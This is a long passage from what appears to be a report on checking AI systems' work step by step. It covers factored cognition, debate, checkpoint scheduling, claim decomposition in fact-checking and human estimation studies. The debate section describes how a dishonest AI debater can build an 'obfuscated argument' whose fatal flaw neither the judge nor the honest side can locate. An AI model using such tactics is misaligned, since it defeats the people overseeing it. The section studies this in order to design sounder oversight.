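Reppert and colleagues at Ought used visible steps to repair programs that answer questions about research papers. They ran a program on papers for which they had the correct answers and opened the record of each failure. If the program had described a trial's placebo wrongly, for instance, they could see whether it had found the wrong passage or misread the right one, and then rework that step. On papers held back for testing, accuracy rose from 25% to 65% for describing placebos, from 53% to 70% for judging whether participants had kept to their treatment, and from 38% to 69% for questions about language-processing papers. These gains are over simpler programs with fewer steps. The reviewers were developers who already knew which answers were wrong, so this is good evidence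 that steps help people repair a known failure, but not that steps help people notice one.

### Can people split the problem?

Factored cognition assumes that a problem can be split into pieces that are easier than the whole. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a person comparing two designs for a public transport system could split the comparison into questions about usefulness, cost and risk. They argue that the split can be wasteful as long as the answers help at all, because even a slightly better answer gives the model something to learn from. They also point out that organisations often outperform individuals, and that copies of a model don't have the conflicting interests of people in an organisation.

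*Solving math problems by relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes a less encouraging experiment from late 2018, in which 103 volunteer programmers took turns on mathematical programming problems without AI. Each had ten minutes before someone new took over the notes and code. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The players started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, although some problems got far more time than others.

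The longest chain had 41 players, and a one-line bug was still there at the end. Goldhaber and Evans think ten minutes was too short to find the bug in such a large problem. One player recalled sometimes spending the whole turn reading what others had tried. The same player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

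This suggests that splitting a task well helps, but that people don't reliably do it under time pressure. The players had little practice, though. They could also see all the earlier notes, so the experiment didn't test work on isolated pieces.

### Can someone judge a piece without seeing the rest?

The second assumption is that a reviewer needs little context. Ought (2020) tested it, again using only people. Someone read a whole film review and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. They built a case for the claim out of subclaims and short quotations, and another reader added quotations against it. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. The claim passed only if every step passed. Ought analysed 49 claims and 2,722 judgments.

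Accuracy was 55% when judges saw only the claim, 65% when they also saw quotations, and 69% when the case had both subclaims and quotations. Ought chose the pass marks after seeing the data, and with other pass marks the last figure dropped as low as 55%. At the pass marks that gave 69%, only one of the 25 false claims passed, but 14 of the 24 true ones failed, a high rate of underreliance. Ought also had no comparison group of judges who read the whole review, so the gains may come from seeing any evidence, rather than from seeing it in pieces.

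Missing context caused some of the errors. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, which was clear from the full review but not from any short quotation.

Ought examined nine false claims that had passed under a different pass mark. In eight of them, the judges hadn't noticed that a key piece of evidence was missing. The opposing reader could reply only with quotations, so they couldn't easily point out that something was missing.

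Models have trouble with missing context too. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to summarise novels. A fixed program cut each book into passages, and the model summarised those, then summarised the summaries until one remained. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand, which the rest of the chapter shows is an invitation to dance. The model saw only the passage and some earlier summaries, and it reported a proposal of marriage. A reviewer with only the same passage could easily have approved that summary.

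Trained labellers wrote and compared summaries of single pieces without reading the book. Wu and colleagues estimate that each judgment would have cost more than 50 times as much if it had come from someone who had read the entire book.

### Do correct pieces make a correct whole?

Factored cognition also assumes that the pieces are put back together soundly. For one film review that Ought used, the subclaims were that the reviewer stressed the film's political statements and was excited that the film was spreading despite a ban in China. The main claim was that the reviewer was glad the film's political message had reached the world. The reviewer was in fact glad to see its artistic treatment of history spread, so the main claim only seemed to follow from the subclaims. Judges missed this integration error.

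Models make similar mistakes. Reppert and colleagues cite work by Press and others, who found that a model got the main question wrong about 40% of the time even when it had answered every subquestion correctly.

A single wrong piece can also spoil the whole. EleutherAI, a research group, gave GPT-3 nested sums such as (2 + (5 − 1) × 8) × 9. The model either answered directly or worked from the inside outwards, one operation at a time. In a harder, branching version, it had to work out several function values in separate queries and then combine them. Depth is the number of layers, and the figures are percentages of correct answers:

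| Depth | Nested, in steps | Nested, direct | Branching, in pieces | Branching, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 15 | 22 | 3 |
| 2 | 39 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 17 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Splitting the problems helped at every depth, but by depth 3 the model was usually wrong with or without it. The share of incorrect steps in the nested sums rose from 34% to 80%, so the individual steps had also become too hard. The branching version is closer to true factored cognition, and it went wrong sooner. On realistic word problems with five possible answers, GPT-3 scored about 22% when given worked steps as examples, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. EleutherAI suspects that the examples left out the hard part, which was deciding what to calculate. Current models solve far harder mathematics, so only the pattern in these results is still of interest.

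Errors built up in the book summaries too. Wu and colleagues had two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rate the summaries out of seven. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored six and just over 15% scored five, but its average score was well below that of summaries written by people. Summaries of whole books also scored lower than summaries of individual pieces. Some of what matters in a novel is lost when a program splits it into pieces. For example, a growing resentment between two characters might appear only as small details, each too minor to make it into a chapter summary.

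### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The remaining assumption is that an error shows up somewhere a checker can find it. Research on debate, a close relative of amplification, cast doubt on this. In a debate, two AI systems defend different answers by breaking them into smaller claims, and a person judges only the small claim that decides the dispute. Researchers hoped that an honest debater could always lead the judge to the flaw in a dishonest case. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported tests in which people played all the parts and argued about physics problems. Dishonest debaters could often build a case with a fatal error that neither side could find. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

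They illustrate it with a very large number, RSA-2048. A quick test can prove that such a number has factors without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and none above it, and therefore has none at all. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but can't tell which without finding a factor, which is extremely hard. If the honest debater challenges one at random, the dishonest debater can split it into claims about smaller ranges, and almost every range the judge looks at will contain no factors.

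A judge could learn to distrust that trick. The physics arguments were harder to dismiss because they looked like honest ones. To build one, a debater with a wrong answer picks a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and that has about a 50% chance of being true anyway. The debater then adds more claims of the same kind. If the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in 1,000. The argument almost certainly contains a false claim, but the debater doesn't know which one it is.

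Honest arguments can be just as long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano show two that had reached about 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. To side with the honest debater, the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure about a single claim. They conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough for them to find a single flaw, or robust enough to be right unless it has many flaws. They think that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument, and that amplification has the same limit.

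The owner's forecast has perhaps a dozen steps, and she can read all of them. The problem is more serious for a record of thousands of agent actions, even if nobody is trying to deceive her. If one step in 1,000 is wrong and she checks 20 at random, she has a 2% chance of finding the error.

### Scoring an argument without finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules under which nobody has to find the flaw in an answer. One model, the prover, splits its answer into subclaims, and another, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and marks its estimate as too high or too low. The models repeat this process on the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge. The prover gains when an estimate is wrong in the direction it marked and loses when the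 estimate is wrong in the other direction.

Suppose the prover splits a false answer into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither model can tell which. Under the older rules, the honest side had to guess which one was false. Here the estimator gives each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. That estimate is probably off by only ten percentage points for whichever subclaim the prover picks, so the prover gains little. After a second split of the same kind, the error is about one point.

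Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under these rules, an honest prover can win if it can answer all the subclaims and its argument is stable. They also prove that an estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average winnings low, even when the argument is unstable, without needing vastly more computing power than the prover. Each split must have few parts, however, because their bound on the estimator's work grows at least eightfold with every extra subclaim.

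Stability measures how much a conclusion depends on any one part being right. It requires that if each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument. Suppose 40 out of 60 studies find that a drug works. Reversing ten of those 40 removes the majority. If someone picks the ten at random, each of the 40 has a 25% chance of being reversed and the majority is certain to disappear, so ρ is 4. In an argument with 100 steps that must all be right, one wrong step is enough to change the conclusion. If someone picks that step at random, each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 100.

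The honest prover's guaranteed payoff is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. With three levels, the payoff is 1/256 for the drug studies and 1/100,000,000 for an argument with a ρ of 100 at every level. A long chain in which everything must be right therefore gives almost no usable signal for training. For this reason, the rules reject some correct arguments, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this to avoid approving false ones.

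Three members of the team found and corrected an error in how an early version of the main theorem defined stability. The result concerns models in training, and a shop owner couldn't run the procedure herself. She could still borrow the idea of stability by trusting a forecast supported by several years of sales more than one that depends on a single growth rate.

### What has followed

Later work often splits tasks to help models finish long jobs, and software does the checking. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), each call to a model performs just one step. The system can fail at any of a million steps, but it can correct errors easily because it handles each step separately. It also discards any reply whose form suggests a mistake. Strict splitting can therefore work on an enormous scale, at least for a task that has clear smallest steps, unlike deciding how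 to sell a shop's stock.

Researchers are still working out who should split tasks and how far to split them. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a survey, finds that splits designed by people suit familiar processes and can include checks for a model's known weaknesses, but adapt poorly to individual cases. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey mainly about agents that act in physical surroundings, concludes that no single depth of splitting suits every task. Neither question is about human reviewers, but Ought studied them at the start, and some recent trials with laypeople have done so again.

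### How the formal and informal versions differ

Factored cognition limits the context each worker sees so that the pieces stay small and a model can learn from them. The owner's checks work for nearly the opposite reason, because she can use what she knows about her shop at any step. But she checks only one forecast at a time, and her corrections may not help the next person who has a market stall.

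| | Factored cognition | Informal checking by a user |
|---|---|---|
| Who splits the task | A person, a fixed program or a model, as part of a set procedure | The user, the tool's designer or the model, often after something looks wrong |
| Whether the parts are isolated | Mostly: each worker sees one piece and little else | Rarely: the user can see the whole job |
| Who recombines the parts | A person or model one level up, using the answers from below | Usually the AI system, before the user starts checking |
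| What happens to a caught error | It lowers the answer's score, or developers repair the step that caused it | The user corrects this result, and the same error may return in the next job |
| Whether the verdict trains the model | Yes in amplification, debate and the book summaries; no in tests that only prompted a model | Usually not |
| What guarantee its proponents claim | Proofs for idealised debates under conditions such as stability; none for everyday tasks | None |

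## When checking in steps catches more errors than checking the whole

Informal step checks come with no guarantee, but we can still work out how good they have to be. The shop owner could check each step of her forecast, or she could carefully check only the finished figure. Which approach leaves fewer errors depends on how often the steps go wrong and how many errors she would notice with each approach.

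### A small model with invented numbers

Suppose a forecast takes six steps, each step has a 95% chance of being right, and the forecast is sound only if all six are right. If nobody checks anything, 73.5% of forecasts are sound (0.95 to the sixth power) and 26.5% are faulty.

Now suppose the owner checks every step, and catches and fixes 60% of the wrong ones. A step can end up right because the agent got it right (95%) or because she repaired it (60% of the other 5%, which is 3%). Each step is then right 98% of the time, and all six are right 88.6% of the time, so 11.4% of forecasts still contain an error. With n steps, a chance p that each is right, and a chance d that she catches and fixes a wrong one, the chance that an error survives is:

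1 − (p + (1 − p) × d)^n

Her step checks have removed about 57% of the faulty forecasts. A whole-output check would have to catch and fix more than that to do better, which is plausible. In the earlier made-up example, 12 of the 20 faulty forecasts (60%) looked wrong to her, but she would still have had to go through the steps of those 12 to repair them.

Omissions weaken the case for step checks. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the forecast leaves out something it needs, as the agent left out Easter, and that no step check can reveal this. Then 33.8% of forecasts are faulty without any checks, and 20.3% are faulty with the same step checks as before. The break-even point falls to about 40%. Integration errors would have the same effect.

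The result also depends heavily on how good the owner is at judging a step:

| Wrong steps she catches and fixes | Faulty forecasts left, no omissions | Break-even for a whole-output check | Faulty forecasts left, 10% omissions | Break-even for a whole-output check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 19.2% | 27% | 27.3% | 19% |
| 60% | 11.4% | 57% | 20.3% | 40% |
| 90% | 3.0% | 89% | 12.7% | 63% |

Even if she caught every wrong step, the 10% with omissions would remain, so there is reason to check both the steps and the whole when there is time. If she checked the steps and then caught 40% of the remaining faults by looking at the whole, the 20.3% would fall to about 12%.

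### The cost of false alarms

The owner will sometimes object to a step that is right. If she does this with 5% of sound steps, she has a 26.5% chance of raising at least one false alarm on a forecast whose six steps are all sound. Out of 1,000 forecasts with no omissions, about 735 are sound before she checks them and 265 are faulty. She would needlessly question 195 of the sound ones, which is more than the 151 faulty ones she would rescue.

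A false alarm may take her only a few minutes if she looks again and sees that the step is fine. It does more damage if she "corrects" the step. If she wrongly changed every sound step she questioned, 34% of forecasts would end up faulty, more than if she hadn't checked at all. With these numbers, step checks stop reducing errors once she wrongly changes more than about 63% of the sound steps she questions.

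### What the formula gets wrong

The formula assumes that errors in different steps are independent. In practice errors cluster, because later steps use the results of earlier ones. An agent that misreads a date format may drop the stall sales in one step and then calculate growth from incomplete data in the next. If each step still has a 95% chance of being right, clustering means that fewer forecasts are faulty, but the faulty ones contain more mistakes on average. Finding one mistake may then lead the owner to the others.

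A user's successes and failures at catching wrong steps also cluster. If 60% of users catch every wrong step and 40% catch none, users still catch 60% of wrong steps on average, and 10.6% of forecasts stay faulty, close to the 11.4% from the formula. But all of those faulty forecasts belong to the second group, who get no protection from checking, and an average detection rate can hide this.

The chance of catching an error probably also depends on how the task is split. Smaller steps are easier to judge, but there are more of them, and the user may stop paying attention before reaching the end. Steps that are hard for the agent may also be hard for the user to check, in which case a detection rate measured on easy mistakes would overestimate how often users catch errors.

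Finally, the formula assumes that fixing a step always helps. If the owner corrected only the growth rate but not the missing stall sales, her forecast for March would fall from £21,700 to about £20,300, further from the £23,400 she would get by fixing everything.

### Choosing when the agent should stop

The owner can check after some steps, rather than after every step or only at the end. After watching eight people supervise agents, Zhou and colleagues built a model that places checkpoints to minimise the expected time until the whole task is done correctly.

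The model starts from the agent's planned sequence of actions. After each action, the work is in a correct state if everything so far is right and an incorrect state otherwise. There is also a starting state and a finished state. At each point, the system can carry out the next action or ask the user to verify the work. Once the work is incorrect, it stays incorrect until the user steps in.

If the user finds the work correct at a checkpoint, all the steps so far count as verified. If not, diagnosis, correction and redo follow as in the earlier study, except that the user searches for the error only from the last verified step. Only the steps before the first error then count as verified.

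T[i, j] is the expected time still needed when the user has verified everything up to step i and the next checkpoint comes after step j. It has three parts:

- the time to confirm the work at step j
- the chance that steps i + 1 to j are all right, multiplied by the shortest expected time from j onwards
- for each step m that could contain the first error, the chance that it does, multiplied by the time to diagnose the error, correct it and redo steps m to j, plus the shortest expected time from m − 1 onwards

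"Shortest" means that the next checkpoint is in the best possible place, so each value of T depends on other values of T. The algorithm solves this by working backwards from the final check, which always comes after the last step. Once the work passes that check, the remaining time is zero.

In Zhou and colleagues' example, the agent takes five steps, with success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. Confirming the work, diagnosing one step and redoing one step each take one unit of time. Zhou and colleagues leave out the time spent explaining corrections because the user has to fix every error no matter when the checks happen.

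When the user has verified four steps, confirming step 5 takes one unit. There is a 15% chance that step 5 is wrong, in which case the user needs two more units, one to diagnose the error and one to redo the step, and must then confirm it again. Finishing from this point takes 1.53 units on average. With three steps verified, finishing takes 3.0 units if the user stops to check after step 4 and 2.4 if they go straight on to step 5, so the extra checkpoint isn't worth it.

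Continuing the calculation back to the first step gives a best schedule with checkpoints after steps 2 and 5. It takes about 7.5 units, compared with 9.0 for checking every step and 9.7 for checking only at the end. The early checkpoint helps because the first two steps are the least reliable, and an error there would spoil the most work. If the user finds that step 2 was wrong, only step 1 counts as verified, and the next checkpoint comes after step 3 instead of step 5.

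More reliable agents get fewer checkpoints. In a simulated image-editing task with 16 steps, the model placed a check after nearly every step when each step had at most a 70% chance of being right. At 99%, it placed only one check, at the end.

That advice is sound only if the user catches every error at a checkpoint, as the model assumes. With 16 steps that are each 99% reliable, about 15% of results are faulty. If the user missed half of these at the end, about 7% of all results would stay faulty, and the model would count those tasks as finished on time. The model minimises time spent rather than errors missed, and the group's own earlier study showed that people do miss errors. The model also assumes that the agent's list of actions is complete, so it doesn't account for omissions.

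Zhou and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. Their model assumes a clear difference between right and wrong output, which a hotel booking or a sales forecast may not have. They suggest that future versions count money and risk as well as time, and require a check before any high-stakes action, however accurate the agent is.

### Testing the checkpoints on 48 people

To test the schedule, Zhou and colleagues recruited 48 people from a university community. Most of them (85%) used language models at least weekly, and 28% called themselves advanced users of AI agents, so they were not typical laypeople. Participants supervised a simulated agent with fixed speed and accuracy rather than a live model. The researchers planted errors based on failures of real agents, such as not replacing an item that was out of stock.

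Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. They also did one extra trial with no error.

| Task | Steps | Assumed accuracy per step | Time saved by checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a shopping cart | 8 | 87.5% | 17.4% |
| Editing an image | 12 | 91% | 7.5% |
| Playing the cooking game Overcooked | 16 | 93% | 15.6% |

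Overall, the checkpoints cut the average time from 265 seconds to 229, or 13.5%. They saved about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. People spent most of each trial waiting for the agent, so the checkpoints helped largely by reducing the work it had to redo. Each confirmation also took 38% less time because people had fewer steps to review.

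Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, seven preferred checking at the end and two had no preference. The same share agreed that intermediate checks reduced errors, but this was only their impression. Zhou and colleagues report how long people took, but not how many planted errors they missed under each arrangement. Six of the seven trials each participant completed contained an error, which would make anyone check more carefully. A user whose agent is nearly always right has less reason to look closely when it pauses for a check.

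The experiment compared the checkpoints only with a single check at the end. In separate simulations, Zhou and colleagues also compared them with randomly placed checkpoints. The model's schedule was only slightly faster than the best random policy, so most of the benefit seems to come from having a suitable number of checks. A designer who can't estimate the accuracy of every step could still get much of that benefit.

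### When splitting adds errors of its own

These calculations assume that dividing the work doesn't change it, but experiments on AI systems suggest that it does. The experiments show what can be lost when a task is split, before anyone checks the parts. No person did the checking, so they can't show how well a shop owner would do it.

Many automatic fact-checkers break a text into small claims, look up evidence for each, judge them separately and combine the verdicts. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, describe a trade-off in this method. Small claims are easier to judge, but the splitting introduces mistakes, and each extra claim needs another search that can bring back misleading evidence. In simplified form, they compare two products:

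- whole text: accuracy on the whole × (1 − error from one search)
- split text: accuracy on the parts × (1 − error from splitting and from all the searches)

As an invented example, suppose error lowers a checker's score by 5% when the text is whole and by 15% when it is split. If splitting raises a weak checker's accuracy from 60% to 80%, its final score rises from 57% to 68%. If splitting raises a strong checker's accuracy from 88% to 92%, its final score falls from about 84% to 78%, because the easier claims improve its accuracy too little to offset the extra error.

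Hu and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they tried three ways of splitting. The scores below average a checker's accuracy on supported and unsupported texts, so guessing would score 50:

| Checker | Text | Judged whole | Judged in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore (weaker) | Single claims from Wikipedia | 54.8 | 52.2–56.9 |
| Minicheck (stronger) | The same claims | 80.0 | 71.1–76.8 |
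| Minicheck | The same claims with the sentences before them | 55.5 | 55.6–56.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Answers written by ChatGPT | 65.3 | 57.9–67.3 |

Whether splitting helped also depended on the length of the text. In another test, Hu and colleagues combined one to nine sentences from Bing Chat's answers and controlled how many parts each combination was split into. They measured performance by F1 score, which reflects both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections and has a maximum of 1. For single sentences, the score fell from 0.94 to 0.85 as the number of parts rose from one to nine. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 with no split to 0.73 with six parts, then fell back to 0.62 with nine.

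Hu and colleagues examined cases where splitting had made the result worse and found missing context, vague wording, needless fragments and changed meanings. A split could drop the "because" that linked two facts, or leave a claim about "the research" without saying which research. Some of these faults can be repaired. When they had a model review the list of parts for faults and rewrite it, GPT-4o-mini's lowest score in the table rose from 57.9 to 67.0.

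Even a reasonable split may not help a strong checker. *MiniCheck* (2024), the paper that introduced the stronger checker in the table, reports that splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4's performance and raised the cost to two to four times as much.

Splitting a text very finely can also make it look better than it is. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites research showing that trivial subclaims inflate scores. If one of two claims is false, the text scores 50%. If the true claim is split into nine obvious statements, the text scores 90%, even though it still contains the same false claim. A display showing that 19 of 20 steps passed could mislead the owner in the same way.

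### Each part needs its own evidence

The evidence a checker sees with each part also matters. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) split 399 complicated rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims. For each smaller claim, human annotators marked the relevant sentences in news articles and gave a verdict. A mid-sized open model, Qwen3-14B, then judged the original rumours.

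The model had an F1 score of 56.4 out of 100 when it judged each rumour as a whole. When it also received the smaller claims with the annotators' verdicts, and all the articles repeated for each claim, it scored 58.7, a gain small enough to be due to chance. It scored 62.7 when each claim came with only the relevant sentences instead of all the articles.

Those runs used human verdicts on the parts, which a real system wouldn't have. When Qwen supplied the verdicts, the score was 59.6 with the relevant sentences, but only 43.4 with all the articles repeated. Mistaken verdicts lowered the score far more when the model had no specific evidence to check them against.

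A second program was worse than Qwen at judging the parts, but with the relevant sentences it led to a nearly equal final score of 58.4. Akhter and colleagues attribute this to its tendency to answer "unverified" where Qwen would give a definite answer, although its results varied a lot between runs.

For the shop, the equivalent would be to show the owner each step beside only the rows it used, not the whole spreadsheet, and to let her say she can't tell. Whether this would help people is untested here. Akhter and colleagues leave open whether splitting claims into parts would help human fact-checkers find problems or just give them more to read.

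### True parts that add up to a false story

Integration errors are hard for automatic checkers too. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test by reordering the events in summaries of books and television episodes so that each story implied different causes. In their example, Mike's violence comes before a break-up and Amy's later outing with John. When the outing is moved to the start, it seems to have provoked the violence, even though every event happened.

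GPT-4o-mini had to tell true summaries from false ones in which only the order of events was wrong. It scored 64% when it compared the whole summary with the source, but 50% when it checked fact by fact, because splitting the summary removed the order. The score is the probability that a checker rates a true summary above a false one, so 50% is chance. Even 64% is poor, so checking the whole summary can't be relied on to catch these errors. Zheng and colleagues did better than existing split methods by checking the order as well as the facts.

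### When models gain from dividing the work

Splitting affects how well models do a task, as well as how well they check one. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) separates three sources of loss when several models share a long document. Some information depends on links between the pieces, each model makes mistakes on its own piece, and another model may combine the results badly. The shares of quality kept at each stage multiply, so if each stage keeps 90%, the final result keeps about 73%.

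Suppose the owner wants to know her second-worst day of the year, and four models take one quarter each. If each reports only the worst day in its quarter, the second-worst day of the year goes unreported whenever it falls in the same quarter as the worst. Better models wouldn't help, because the instructions call for only one day per quarter. Having each model report its two worst days fixes this. Xu and colleagues give a similar example and use the term "silo effect" for cases where losses between the pieces dominate.

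A single model performs worse as its input grows. Xu and colleagues prove that if this loss in performance grows faster than the length of the input, while the loss for each piece stays below a fixed limit, splitting the input must give better results beyond some length. The models they tested, such as GPT-4o, are now old, so that length has probably changed.

The kind of task matters at least as much as its length. In *Select-Then-Decompose*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared direct answers from GPT-4o-mini with five ways of working in steps. On a set of hard mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 17% to 52% with the best method. On questions that combine facts from several documents, the best method raised the score from 60% to 65%, but another lowered it to 53%. In further tests on mathematics, using a stronger model to carry out the steps helped more than using one to plan them.

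Dividing work also divides the available effort. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) held the total amount of reasoning fixed and found that, beyond three or four agents, each agent had too little left to reason well. Similarly, a person with ten minutes to check 30 steps has an average of only 20 seconds for each.

Even recent models can make more errors when they handle everything together. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) took difficult science questions that a model had answered correctly three times out of three and put ten of them into a single prompt. Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by about seven percentage points. Some of that drop may be chance, since three correct answers don't guarantee a fourth. The questions were also unrelated, so nothing was lost by separating them. The steps of a sales forecast depend on one another, and whoever splits them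 has to keep track of how.

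## What studies of divided human work found

Researchers studied how people divide up tasks long before anyone could hand those tasks to an AI system. Their experiments involve nothing peculiar to AI, such as a model's fluent explanations, so they show the effects of splitting a task more clearly. One of the oldest deals with the shop owner's hardest problem, noticing that Easter was missing.

### A diagram with branches missing

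A fault tree is a diagram that sorts a system's possible failures into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978, reprinted 2012), in *Fault Trees*, used one that showed why a car might not start. Its seven main branches were the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". Experienced mechanics imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged under each branch. Other mechanics did the same using the tree with three branches removed.

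Cars still fail for the missing reasons, so the second group should have counted all those cases under "all other problems". As an invented example, if the first group put 40 cases under the three branches and six under "all other problems", the second group should put 46 there. In the experiment, the mechanics raised that figure by only about half as much as they should have, which here would give 26. The remaining 20 cases would go to causes still on the diagram, making those look more common than they are. College students, who knew less about cars, raised the figure even less.

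The tree had a branch for "all other problems", which reminded people that it was incomplete. An "anything else?" line at the end of an AI agent's list may therefore help less than its designer hopes. If the agent lists date formats, refunds and growth as the things that could make the forecast wrong, the owner will probably underestimate the risk from everything else. The mechanics might have done better, though, if someone had asked them to look for missing branches. In a later experiment closer to the owner's situation, business users missed things that an AI had left out.

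Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, set out to test three possible explanations. People may not think of causes that the tree leaves out. They may be unsure where a missing cause belongs and count it under a remaining branch. Or they may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important. The remedy depends on the explanation. Warning the owner that the agent's list may be incomplete would help if she trusts the list too much, but not if she can't think of anything else.

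Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch more important when it was split into two. An agent that lists four steps for cleaning the data and one for estimating growth could therefore draw the owner's attention to the data, even though the growth rate is where her knowledge of the rival shop matters.

### Estimating a number from its parts

A whole-output check often means comparing the answer with one's own rough estimate, as the owner did when she remembered last March. Someone who has no idea how big the answer should be can try to build an estimate from smaller ones. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, tested this on 151 students at the University of Pennsylvania. About half guessed quantities directly, such as the weight of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. The others answered smaller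 questions, such as how many people smoked and how many cigarettes they smoked a day. Two of the researchers and another professor had written these smaller questions without knowing the answers.

The researchers scored each estimate by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller. A perfect estimate scores 1, and if the true value is 10, guesses of 2 and 50 both score 5. By this measure, the typical estimate built from parts was better than the typical direct guess in 11 of 13 comparisons, equal in one and worse in one. For tobacco, 64% of direct guesses were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of estimates built from parts.

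One question was how many postcards Philadelphia students had sent in for a radio station's contest. The answer was 66.5 million, but the researchers originally printed it as 66.5 billion. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) admit that nobody caught the error in proofreading and that other papers repeated it without question. Even specialists can miss an error in a very large number when they judge it only by how it looks.

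MacGregor and Armstrong also found that splitting was less widely useful than the first study had suggested. They recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and randomly assigned them to guess directly or in parts. These are the average error scores for seven of their ten questions, where 1 is perfect:

| Question | Guessed directly | Built from parts |
|---|---|---|
| Car accidents in the US per year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
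| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Bank failures in a year | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Splitting helped on five of the six questions whose answers were in the millions or billions. It hurt on three of the four whose answers were about 4,000 or less. The losses on *TV Guide*, bank failures and presidents were small enough to be due to chance, but the loss on Argentine immigrants was not.

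Splitting an estimate into parts works only if the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. When people estimated the number of Argentine immigrants, the parts weren't easier, because guesses about each part varied as widely as guesses about the total. The median guess for one part, the population of the United States, was wrong by a factor of almost two.

Errors in the parts can also compound. Suppose the owner estimates sales by multiplying the number of customers by what each one spends. If both figures are 20% too high, the result is 44% too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). If one is 20% too high and the other 20% too low, the errors nearly cancel out. Adding parts is safer. If the estimates for shop sales and stall sales are each 20% too high, the total is only 20% too high. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a later guide to the method, warns that multiplying is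 especially sensitive to correlated errors.

Splitting a question into parts seems to have prevented very large errors without making people precise. Those who guessed directly expected 39% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, but 11% were. For those who worked in parts, the figures were 33% and 9%. The people who worked in parts were slightly less overconfident, perhaps because the extra work made them notice how little they knew. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment with an AI assistant, by contrast, people's confidence rose.

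Armstrong and colleagues briefly examined who should do the splitting, comparing 11 people who split two problems themselves with 11 who received a ready-made split. Those who did their own splitting did worse on both problems, but with so few people the differences could easily be due to chance.

The owner already has a good sense of her monthly sales, so guessing at the parts from memory might make her own estimate worse. But unlike the participants, she can consult records instead of guessing.

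### Small jobs for paid strangers

Crowdsourcing platforms pay people online to do small pieces of work, often called microtasks. In *Break It Down*, Cheng, Teevan and colleagues (2015) tested whether splitting a task into small pieces in itself improves the work. They assigned each of 110 paid online workers one of three kinds of task: adding up ten items on a receipt, sorting seven lines by how many odd numbers they contained, or transcribing about 30 seconds of speech. Everyone did their task both whole and in pieces. In the split version of the receipt task, people saw one item at a time and typed a running total.

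People made fewer mistakes in all three kinds of task when the work was split into pieces, and 77% preferred working that way. Split work usually took longer, by about 42 seconds for the receipt. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the extra typing helped because people no longer had to hold intermediate results in their heads. Transcription took about as long either way, probably because people given the whole recording split it themselves by pausing it repeatedly.

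These tasks were unusually well suited to splitting. Each could be divided in an obvious way, and one person did all the pieces, so nothing was lost in passing work between people. Cheng and colleagues point out that many complex tasks have no such obvious structure. Their participants were also doing the work themselves, which is easier to split than checking someone else's work.

Other crowd systems gave the pieces to different people so that they could catch one another's mistakes. The best known is Find-Fix-Verify, from a 2010 word processor called Soylent that paid strangers to shorten a user's text. Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows*, describe its three stages:

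1. Find: several workers mark passages that could be shorter. A passage goes forward if at least two of them mark it.
2. Fix: other workers rewrite those passages.
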